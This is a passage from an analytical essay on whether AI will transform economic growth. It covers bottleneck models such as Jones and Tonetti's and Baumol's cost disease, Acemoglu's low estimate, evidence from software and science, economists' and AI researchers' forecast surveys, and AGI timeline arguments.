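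The scenario assumes that AI will remain unable to do some essential tasks for decades, and that firms cannot compensate by using more of what AI does well. Those tasks must also take up a large part of the economy's effort. Otherwise the economy could still grow very quickly despite the bottleneck.

### The simplest formula

Suppose a consultant spends five hours on interviews for each report and five hours writing it. If AI writes the report instantly, the consultant can finish two reports in the same ten hours. Even better AI writing would not make a third possible, because interviews now take up all the time.

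More generally, suppose every product needs its tasks in fixed proportions and AI makes a share s of the work free and instant. If people move to the tasks that remain, output rises at most:

- 1 / (1 − s) times

Automating half the work doubles output, and automating nine tenths raises output tenfold. Spread over 20 years, these gains amount to growth from AI alone of about 3.5% a year in the first case and 12% in the second.

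Both figures would clearly break the trend, since American income per person has historically grown by about 2% a year. A bottleneck limits the total gain, but the limit can be high. For growth to stay near its trend, AI has to automate much less of the work or automate it much more slowly. Automating a tenth of all work over 20 years adds about 0.5% a year, and automating a third over 40 years adds 1%.

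If AI makes a share s of the work k times faster rather than instant, output is multiplied by 1 / (1 − s + s/k). A consultant who writes 100 times faster finishes 1.98 reports in ten hours, so writing even faster would add almost nothing.

### When one task can replace another

Few products require tasks in exactly fixed proportions. A hospital short of nurses, for example, can use more monitoring equipment. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The proportions are fixed when σ is zero. When σ is one and the price of an input falls, buyers purchase just enough more of it to keep its share of their spending the same.

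The gain also depends on whether people and equipment can move from the automated tasks to the remaining ones. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the gain as 1 / (1 − s) raised to a power, which is 1 / (1 − σ) if they can move freely and σ / (1 − σ) if the remaining tasks get no extra people or equipment.

| Elasticity | Half the work free, nobody moves | Half free, everyone moves | Nine tenths free, nobody moves | Nine tenths free, everyone moves |
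|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no gain | 2 times | no gain | 10 times |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 2.7 times | 2.7 times | 27 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 1 | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit |

At an elasticity of substitution of one, no task can cap output, so making a single task free would be enough for unlimited output. The history of computing suggests that the true elasticity is lower. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers rose only from 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to about 3%. Computing prices fell faster than use grew, as expected if computing cannot easily replace other inputs.

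Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They draw on studies of how easily capital replaces labour, which put the elasticity between 0.3 and 0.7, and argue that it should be lower between individual tasks. The table shows that whether workers can change occupations matters at least as much as the exact elasticity, since a redundant analyst who cannot become an electrician does little to relieve a shortage of electricians.

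### Cost disease

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described the cost disease, which affects work that never gets faster. A Schubert string quartet needs as many players today as it ever did. As other industries become more productive, they pay higher wages, so ensembles must pay more too or lose their musicians. Concerts therefore become more expensive relative to factory goods. Slow sectors like this take up a growing share of spending, which holds back the economy's average growth.

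*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), by Aghion, Jones and Jones, applies the idea to AI and argues that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one version of their model, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, until people do almost none of them. Yet growth stays steady, and the owners of the machines receive only about a third of all income, because what the machines make becomes so cheap.

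In such an economy, AI could do most kinds of work, which would meet half of the test for a general-purpose transformation, but growth would stay on trend.

The same reasoning applies to research. When tasks cannot easily replace one another, growth explodes in the model only if machines can do all of them, and perhaps not even then. Computers have become about 100 billion times faster since the Second World War, but power stations have little room to improve because of the laws of thermodynamics. Good ideas may also become harder to find. Aghion and colleagues compare research to fishing in a pond, where AI could replace the fishermen without adding any fish.

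### Weak links and how long they last

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who co-wrote both papers, calls the slow tasks weak links. The term comes from a theory named after the rubber O-rings whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones still expects AI to be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but he argues that the largest gains have to wait until machines can do the vast majority of tasks.

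Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. Jones and Tonetti calculate that an unlimited supply of it would raise GDP by at most about 2% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and by less if it is 0.3. They also calculate that unlimited productivity in half of what workers do, which represents all cognitive work and accounts for a third of GDP, would raise GDP by just under a fifth.

That second figure assumes that nobody moves into the remaining tasks. If the displaced office workers could do those tasks equally well, and had the equipment they needed, the same model would give a rise of nearly 80%. The actual rise probably lies between the two figures and depends a good deal on retraining.

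Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which automation produces new ideas and those ideas allow more automation. In the slower simulation, machines improve at the rate they have across American business since 1950. Growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been on the old trend. In the faster one, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth approaches 10% by 2040, or 13% in the newer version Jones presented in May 2026.

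If machines can eventually do every task, growth explodes, but if people always have to do 5% of them, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people themselves improve. In the slower simulation, these two futures look the same for about 75 years, so decades of ordinary growth would not show which one was coming. Jones and Tonetti suggest that comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class will need people for at least several decades.

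The simulations depend on unreliable measurements. Jones and Tonetti estimated how many tasks machines had taken over since 1950 by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a method they call a "heroic measurement". Based on ChatGPT's figures, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half as high, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The slower simulation is also sensitive to small errors because its measure of feedback between ideas and automation is 0.95, and growth explodes if it exceeds 1.

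Weak links may also make AI more dangerous in the short run. An attacker has to break only one link to stop the whole chain, so Jones expects some harms, such as an attack on the financial system, to come before most of the benefits.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known low forecast comes from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. He circulated it in 2024, and Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, is the published version. His method multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average saving on each:

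- About 20% of tasks are exposed to AI.
- Employers can profitably automate about 23% of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
- The saving on these averages roughly a tenth of their cost, which gives a productivity gain of about 0.5% over the decade.

That is about 0.05% a year. GDP rises somewhat more, by 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*.

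This estimate is so low mainly because it counts only a small share of tasks, rather than because of bottlenecks. Even if AI made that entire 4.6% of tasks free, the fixed-proportions formula would give a rise of only about 5%. Acemoglu took the share from studies of what AI could do in 2023 and what would have been profitable to automate then. AI agents can do far more now, as their progress on freelance projects shows, so the share should be re-estimated.

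The method also leaves out new products and faster science. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that a paper about AI's whole economic effect should not exclude the most important channels. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same basic approach as Acemoglu but questioned some of his data choices. They estimated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, more than ten times his figure, so the result depends heavily on the choice of inputs.

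### Where the slow tasks are

In *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (The Gradient, 2023), Arjun Ramani, a journalist at The Economist, and Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, tried to identify the slow tasks. They set a lower bar than Karnofsky, calling AI transformative if it pushes growth in income per person above 3% a year, which no leading economy has ever sustained.

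Some of the bottlenecks Ramani and Wang describe are physical, such as handling objects or building houses. Others involve unwritten knowledge, such as what an experienced cook knows that no recipe contains. Ramani and Wang say they constantly meet questions in their own jobs that only some expert can answer. A third group is social, since a teacher has to motivate pupils as well as explain fractions, and somebody has to decide what an economy should produce even if machines produce all of it.

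Several of their technical doubts now look dated. They cited a warning that high-quality text might run out by 2026, but models have kept improving. They also gave tying shoelaces as an example of an easy task that machines could not do. GPT-6.2 Astra has since tied a knot with robot arms, though it remains unreliable.

Their economic argument has held up better, but it needs numbers. They point to housing, energy, transport and health care, which make up more than a third of American GDP and are held back by regulation and complicated physical work. Suppose AI could do nothing in those sectors but made everything else free. With the mix of goods and services fixed, output could still almost triple if workers moved into the four sectors. Over 20 years, that is growth of more than 5% a year. But output would barely rise if licensing rules or a lack of training kept workers out.

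Ramani and Wang also explain how AI can make a bottleneck worse. A resident who opposes a new building can use a chatbot to write a 1,000-page objection in five minutes. A planning officer then has to answer it, which adds to the queue that delays the building.

### Software and science in 2026

Programming is a good place to look for bottlenecks because AI has changed it more than most work. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

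The formula roughly reproduces this gap. If programmers write code 2.8 times as fast and releases rise by 30%, then writing code made up about 36% of the work behind a release. The rest might include deciding what to build, reviewing it and testing it. Even instant coding would then raise releases by only about 56%. These estimates are rough, because the 2.8 comes from a 180% increase at the top of a range, and more coding activity does not always mean more useful code. The result for downloads suggests a further limit outside the software firms, since people have limited time to try new programs.

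He et al. (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share later reversed did not rise, which is an encouraging sign about quality. But developers under such an order can also raise the number by making each change smaller, and a pull request is several steps away from a product that someone uses.

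In science, the bottleneck seems to be moving towards testing and checking, as Codreanu and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI in Science*. They surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk.

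Seven hours is a little over a sixth of a 40-hour week. A scientist who spent all the saved time on the remaining work could produce about a fifth more. That would be a substantial gain, but people are poor judges of how much time a tool saves them, and Google benefits from a high estimate because it sells AI. The answers about backlogs are more persuasive, because a seller of AI has little reason to advertise that side effect.

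### A drug that has to wait

Testing and approving a drug can still take years after AI helps find it. Insilico Medicine used generative AI to find rentosertib, a treatment for lung scarring, and gave the first patient a dose in a Phase 3 trial on September 9, 2026. Phase 3 is the last large test before a company applies for approval, and Insilico says this is the first Phase 3 trial of a drug found with generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if things go well.

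Faster reasoning can only slightly shorten the time it takes to test and approve a lung drug. Doctors have to recruit patients, treat them and wait to see whether their lungs deteriorate more slowly than those of patients who did not get the drug. Regulators then review the results. AI might help find suitable patients or draft the application, but it cannot shorten a year-long treatment period.

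A wait like this delays growth but does not necessarily limit it. If AI found ten good drugs a year instead of one, all ten could enter trials together and come out several years later. The limit would then be the number of willing patients, hospitals and trial staff, which money can increase. A shortage of good candidates is also one reason trials fail so often, so better candidates would waste less of that capacity. Biology makes a delay of some years between the first discoveries and the first cures unavoidable, but it would not be enough to explain a permanently low rate of new cures.

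### What the national figures can reveal

American GDP has grown by about 3% a year since 1947, and productivity by about 2%. A stricter measure, total factor productivity, counts only the growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, it rose by 1.2% a year in private business between 1950 and 2023. That period includes the arrival of the computer, the internet and the smartphone.

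AI has not yet produced an obvious break in economic trends. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) expect a huge transformation eventually, but they wrote in September, in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, that the economic effects had so far been disappointing outside narrow uses like coding and telemarketing. They blame slow adoption, the dip in productivity that often follows a new technology, and the need to reorganise firms. National output figures cannot distinguish these delays from bottlenecks, because a firm that has not yet reorganised and a firm waiting for an inspector both show up as low output.

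A boom limited by bottlenecks would also be hard to see in economy-wide growth figures. In Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, growth rises by only half a percentage point in about 50 years, much less than it usually varies from year to year. Studies of particular industries, such as those on software releases, should reveal a bottleneck sooner.

### When AI can do every task

Critics of these models reply that bottlenecks disappear once AI and robots can do all the work. The formula partly supports them. Raising s from 90% to 95% doubles the possible gain from 10 times to 20 times, and raising it to 99% brings the possible gain to 100 times. The models therefore predict that early automation will have small effects but that the last few steps will have very large ones.

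Much of the disagreement is about whether AI keeps improving. Acemoglu's estimate and the free-software calculation both treat AI as a single shock with no further progress. This isolates one effect, but AI's abilities have changed greatly since 2023. Jones and Tonetti's simulations allow continuing progress, and the dispute there is over its speed. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor argues that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes, and so expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with Jones's 13%.

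Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, says the Jones and Tonetti model omits several things. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks in a fixed pattern, whereas real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are. The model has no separate process by which AI improves AI, and no digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human population. It also leaves out the possibility that AI might help people with the slow tasks it cannot do alone, for example by giving an electrician instant advice about an unfamiliar fuse box. Coey admits that suggesting such changes is far easier than building a model that includes them.

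*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. So bottlenecks alone do not guarantee slow growth, even in theory.

Growiec and colleagues argue that once AI can do every essential task, the slowest-growing input will be the computers and robots it runs on, and that their owners will eventually receive almost all income. Growth would then depend on how quickly factories could build more machines. The number of machines could grow much faster than the human workforce, though land and raw materials would still be limited, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out.

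One kind of bottleneck could remain even if machines were perfect. People may want a human to do certain things, such as play football, hear a confession or sit with a dying parent, even when a robot could do them better. Ramani and Wang call the extra value people place on human work a "human premium" and expect it to grow as everything else gets cheaper. If people came to spend most of their money this way, measured growth could stay low for as long as their tastes lasted. But machines would by then be doing nearly all the other work, and daily life would have changed far more than one would guess from the growth rate.

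## How likely forecasters think these futures are

The models of bottlenecks can produce either decades of ordinary growth or explosive growth, depending on a few poorly measured numbers, so forecasters have to judge which is more likely. No survey described here mentions the seven scenarios by name, but forecasts of growth, employment and the arrival of AGI show roughly how likely people think a future without a general-purpose transformation is. Most economists give such a future a substantial probability.

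### The economists' survey

The largest study of this kind is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026). Many of them work at the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future. Between October 2025 and February 2026, they surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters". Most of the superforecasters had finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence agency.

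Respondents spent eight hours on the survey on average, so they considered their answers carefully. But only about 3% of the experts invited completed it, and only two of the 69 economists were from the group of famous experts, such as Nobel laureates, whom the team had approached.

Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030, then estimated how likely a panel of experts would be to pick each one as the best match for AI's actual abilities. A task counted as something AI could do only if AI could do it as cheaply and reliably as a human professional, whether or not anyone was using AI for it.

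| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Good literature reviews, but rarely a new solution to a hard problem | Automated laboratories that quickly improve existing technologies | Years of research done in months or days |
| Freelance programming | About half of 8-hour jobs | Nearly all jobs of up to 5 days | Better than any human freelancer |
| Fiction | Respectable short stories | Novels a publisher would accept | Prize-winning novels |
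| Household robots | Load a dishwasher slowly in some homes | Do it at human speed in any American home | Wash up in any home in the world and fix the plumbing |
| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |

Economists gave a 61% chance to at least moderate progress. Yet the median economist expected GDP to grow by 2.5% a year in both 2025–29 and 2045–49, close to the recent average of 2.4%. Their most common reason was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, as electricity, cars and personal computers did. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars, and limited supplies of chips and power. Most of them seem to have had the slow-adoption scenario in mind.

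### Growth and jobs under rapid progress

Summaries of the study give different growth rates for the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary gives 3.5% a year, the median economist's forecast for 2045–49. The study's abstract gives "around 4%", the median forecast for the same years among economists and AI experts combined.

| Median forecast of annual GDP growth | 2025–29, all things considered | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, all things considered | 2045–49, rapid |
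|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Economists and AI experts together | 2.5% | 3.5% | 2.9% | 4.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 3.0% | 4.5% |

We can learn little from the 2025–29 figures about an economy with extremely capable AI, because the scenario describes AI at the end of 2030. The forecasts for 2045–49 are more useful. The median economist expects no clear break from the long-run American average growth rate of about 3%, even if AI can outdo the best human workers by 2030.

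Economists expected employment to change more. If progress is rapid, they expected the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one to fall from 62.6% in January 2025 to about 59% at the start of 2030 and 55% at the start of 2050. If progress is slow, they expected it to fall to 59.2% in 2050, mostly because of ageing. The difference between the two scenarios in 2050, about four percentage points, is equivalent to roughly 10 million people. They forecast an unemployment rate of only 6% in the rapid scenario, so most of these people would have stopped looking for work.

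Some individual forecasts were also much more radical than the medians. One superforecaster expected growth of 32% a year, which would make the economy four times as large in five years. That growth rate is about the tenfold acceleration that forecasters often associate with transformative AI. Another response, also from a superforecaster, gave a median forecast of zero for labour force participation in 2050. Even the median economist was very unsure about growth in the rapid scenario, with an 80% range of 1% to 7% for 2045–49.

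The survey's design may have discouraged extreme answers. The forecasting page displayed historical data prominently, and Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to it. They also asked experts to double-check unusual answers, including any growth forecast above 30%, though these checks changed the medians only slightly.

### What the economists disagree about

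The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues found the opposite. They divided the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29 into four parts:

- 79% was each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a given scenario.
- 16% was disagreement between economists about growth within a given scenario.
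- 5% was each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario would happen.
- 0.3% was disagreement between economists about which scenario would happen.

Only the second and fourth parts are disagreement, so differing views of AI's capabilities account for about 2% of it.

The forecasts for 2045–49 show why the share is so small. The middle half of economists gave the rapid scenario a probability between 7% and 20%. The median growth forecast was 3.5% in the rapid scenario and 2.0% in the slow one, so moving 13 percentage points of probability, the width of that range, from slow to rapid adds only 0.2 points to expected growth. But when economists all assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts still ranged from 3.0% to 4.5%.

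The 2% is probably too low, though. The calculation combines the slow and moderate scenarios, and economists disagreed most about how likely the slow one is, with the middle half giving it probabilities from 17% to 60%. The method attributes the effect of that disagreement to differing views about economics. The disagreement could shift a growth forecast for 2025–29 by about a quarter of a percentage point, while the middle half of overall forecasts spanned a full point. Differing views about economics would still explain more of the spread.

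The method is less convincing for 2045–49, because the scenarios describe AI progress only until 2030. Two economists might both assume rapid progress until then but disagree about whether AI will keep improving for another 20 years. The calculation would count this disagreement about AI as one about economics.

### The slow scenario and the AI of late 2026

In some areas, AI had passed the slow scenario by late 2026, four years early. In that scenario, AI rarely solves difficult problems in new ways, whereas Claude has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. By February, models could complete programming tasks longer than the scenario's 8-hour jobs about half the time, and the best agent now produces acceptable work on about two in five freelance projects.

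AI is much further behind in physical work. Driverless cars still can't go everywhere a human driver can, which fits the slow scenario, and language models that control simulated humanoids almost always fail to load a dishwasher. As of December 2026, then, progress is rapid in mathematics but slow in household robotics. An expert panel in 2030 could still choose "slow" if it gave robots a lot of weight, but a 39% chance of that now looks too high.

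Correcting it would raise the economists' growth forecast by only about 0.4 percentage points. Weighting their three median forecasts for 2045–49 by the original probabilities gives growth of about 2.6% a year. Ruling out the slow scenario and scaling up the probabilities of the other two raises this to about 3.0%, which is the historical average.

In February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute put a shorter version of the questions to a second, different group of experts. The median economist in that group gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main study, but expected slightly lower growth in that scenario for 2025–29 (3.0% rather than 3.3%). These results also show that economists can expect faster AI progress without expecting faster economic growth. They don't prove that anyone changed their mind, because the two samples differ in composition as well as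 timing.

### A forecast about mathematics

The second group belongs to a standing panel of 339 experts, which *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, November 2025) describes. The panel offers an early test of how well experts predict AI. One question was about the Millennium Prize Problems, seven math problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute selected in 2000. Only one had been solved. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve another by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and a quarter below 30%.

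It happened in November 2026 with the Riemann hypothesis.

This doesn't by itself show that the experts were badly calibrated. When well-calibrated forecasters give events a 60% chance, about 60% of them happen, so an event like this should happen more often than not. The proof was surprising because it came so early, about a year after Murphy and colleagues published the forecast. A 60% chance spread evenly over 15 years amounts to about 6% a year.

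The panel also seems to have been too cautious about FrontierMath. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on the benchmark's three lower tiers by 2030, and only 23% of experts expected 90% or more. GPT-6 Astra has since nearly solved the harder fourth tier. But the two results aren't independent, since both are about mathematics, where a computer can often check a model's answers. Experts could have underestimated AI in mathematics and still be right about its progress in nursing or management.

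The error is even weaker evidence about economic growth. A proof affects GDP only if it leads to something people can sell or use, and economists had already expected low growth even if AI did years of research in months. Refuting their forecasts would require evidence that capable AI raises output much faster than they assumed, which mathematics cannot provide.

Experts' underestimates of AI progress still give some reason to doubt economists' growth forecasts. If the experts relied too heavily on past trends, economists may be making the same mistake, since they also predict growth largely from history. The panel's forecasts of AI use should provide a better test. For example, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024.

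Panel members were more open to a transformation than the growth forecasts suggest. On average, they gave a 32% chance that AI would matter at least as much as a "technology of the millennium", such as the printing press or the Industrial Revolution. That level of impact is close to the definition of transformative AI, though a technology could affect society that much without a comparable rise in measured GDP.

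### Why researchers gave both 2047 and 2116

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), reports a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave an even chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and an even chance of the full automation of labour by 2116.

For both questions, researchers were instructed to consider what was feasible and to ignore adoption, so the 69 years between these dates are not an estimate of how long society would need to adopt the technology. Labour counted as fully automated once machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone had replaced the workers.

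By those definitions, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Almost the whole gap must therefore come from how the researchers asked the questions or who answered them, rather than from a consistent view of the future. People may picture a "task" as short and well defined, and an "occupation" as the work of a surgeon or head teacher with years of experience and many responsibilities. The occupation question also came after questions about particular jobs, which may have reminded people how hard some jobs are to automate.

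Neither date is obviously right, and quoting only 2047 makes a general worker seem much closer than quoting only 2116 does. Researchers gave both dates in 2023, before the recent progress in mathematics and programming.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

In a 2023 essay, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated a 0.4% chance that transformative AGI will arrive by 2043. They listed ten things that would all have to happen first, estimated the probability of each on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the ten probabilities.

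| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms for AGI | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Its work costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Chip and power production grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
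| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| A pandemic doesn't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

Correcting the estimate for any single step makes only a modest difference. The 16% probability for the cost step looks too low after three years of cheaper computing, but raising it to 80% would lift the total only to 2%. The total is more sensitive to how the steps depend on one another.

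Suppose a project has five steps, each with a 50% chance of success. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five succeed is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Now suppose there are two equally likely worlds. In the first, the technology is easy and each step has a 90% chance. In the second, it is hard and each has a 10% chance. Each step still succeeds half the time overall, but the chance that all five succeed is:

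- ½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.1⁵ ≈ 30%

The total is almost ten times higher because success at one step is a sign that the others will be easy too.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders meant each of their probabilities to take the earlier successes into account, rather than assuming independence. Critics reply that people rarely adjust enough for those successes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this mistake the "multiple-stage fallacy". In a well-known example from 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages in the race for the Republican nomination, or about a 2% chance overall, but Trump won the nomination.

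The 60% estimate for the fourth step, for example, may be too low. By that point in the chain, AGI exists, learns faster than people and costs less than $25 an hour, so engineers could put millions of copies to work on robot design. But AGI might arrive only in 2041, which would leave two years to build the factories. If each of the second to fifth steps had an 80% chance and the rest stayed the same, the overall chance would be about 9%.

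Another objection is that a list of necessary steps can leave out alternative routes. For instance, a shortage of chips matters less if better algorithms let each chip do more work. A forecaster can also make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps and hesitating to give any of them a probability near 100%.

Even if the 0.4% estimate were correct, the chance of a future without a general-purpose transformation could be lower than 99.6%, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require AI to do physical work as well, and by a fixed date. AI that took over most office jobs by 2040 but couldn't build houses would not meet their definition, but it would still transform the economy.

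### From AGI to the replacement of office workers

In *My AI Opinions* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander forecasts the arrival of AGI separately from its adoption, which many forecasts combine. He defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He then estimates the "diffusion gap", the time from that point until AI does half of those jobs. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is shorter than three years and a 50% chance that it is shorter than ten.

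He starts with the personal computer, which took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most of them. He halves that to about ten years because AI has so far spread faster. The gap could be shorter because AGI could do much of the installation and staff training, without the technicians and security experts that computers required. Regulation could make it longer, and accounts for nearly all the probability he gives to a gap of more than ten years. But he notes that regulation has delayed even Waymo by only about five years, and he expects AI to show its value first in jobs that need no government approval.

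His two medians don't add up to an even chance of mass replacement by 2044. If the two estimates are independent, there is a 25% chance that AGI arrives by 2034 and then takes less than ten years to spread. Other combinations, such as AGI in 2038 and a gap of five years, also lead to mass replacement by 2044, so the total chance is higher than 25%, but his published figures don't show by how much. The estimates may not be independent, since whatever made AGI arrive early might also help it spread quickly.

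Alexander agrees with the economists that adoption is hard, but he expects AI to keep improving in the meantime. His median estimate is that it will take four years to get from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. In most of his timelines, AI therefore becomes superhuman before its human-level predecessors have finished spreading through the economy. In the future he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031, AI has automated more than half of all jobs by the late 2030s, and GDP "goes vertical" soon afterwards. The median economist, by contrast, expects growth of 2.5% a year in the late 2040s.
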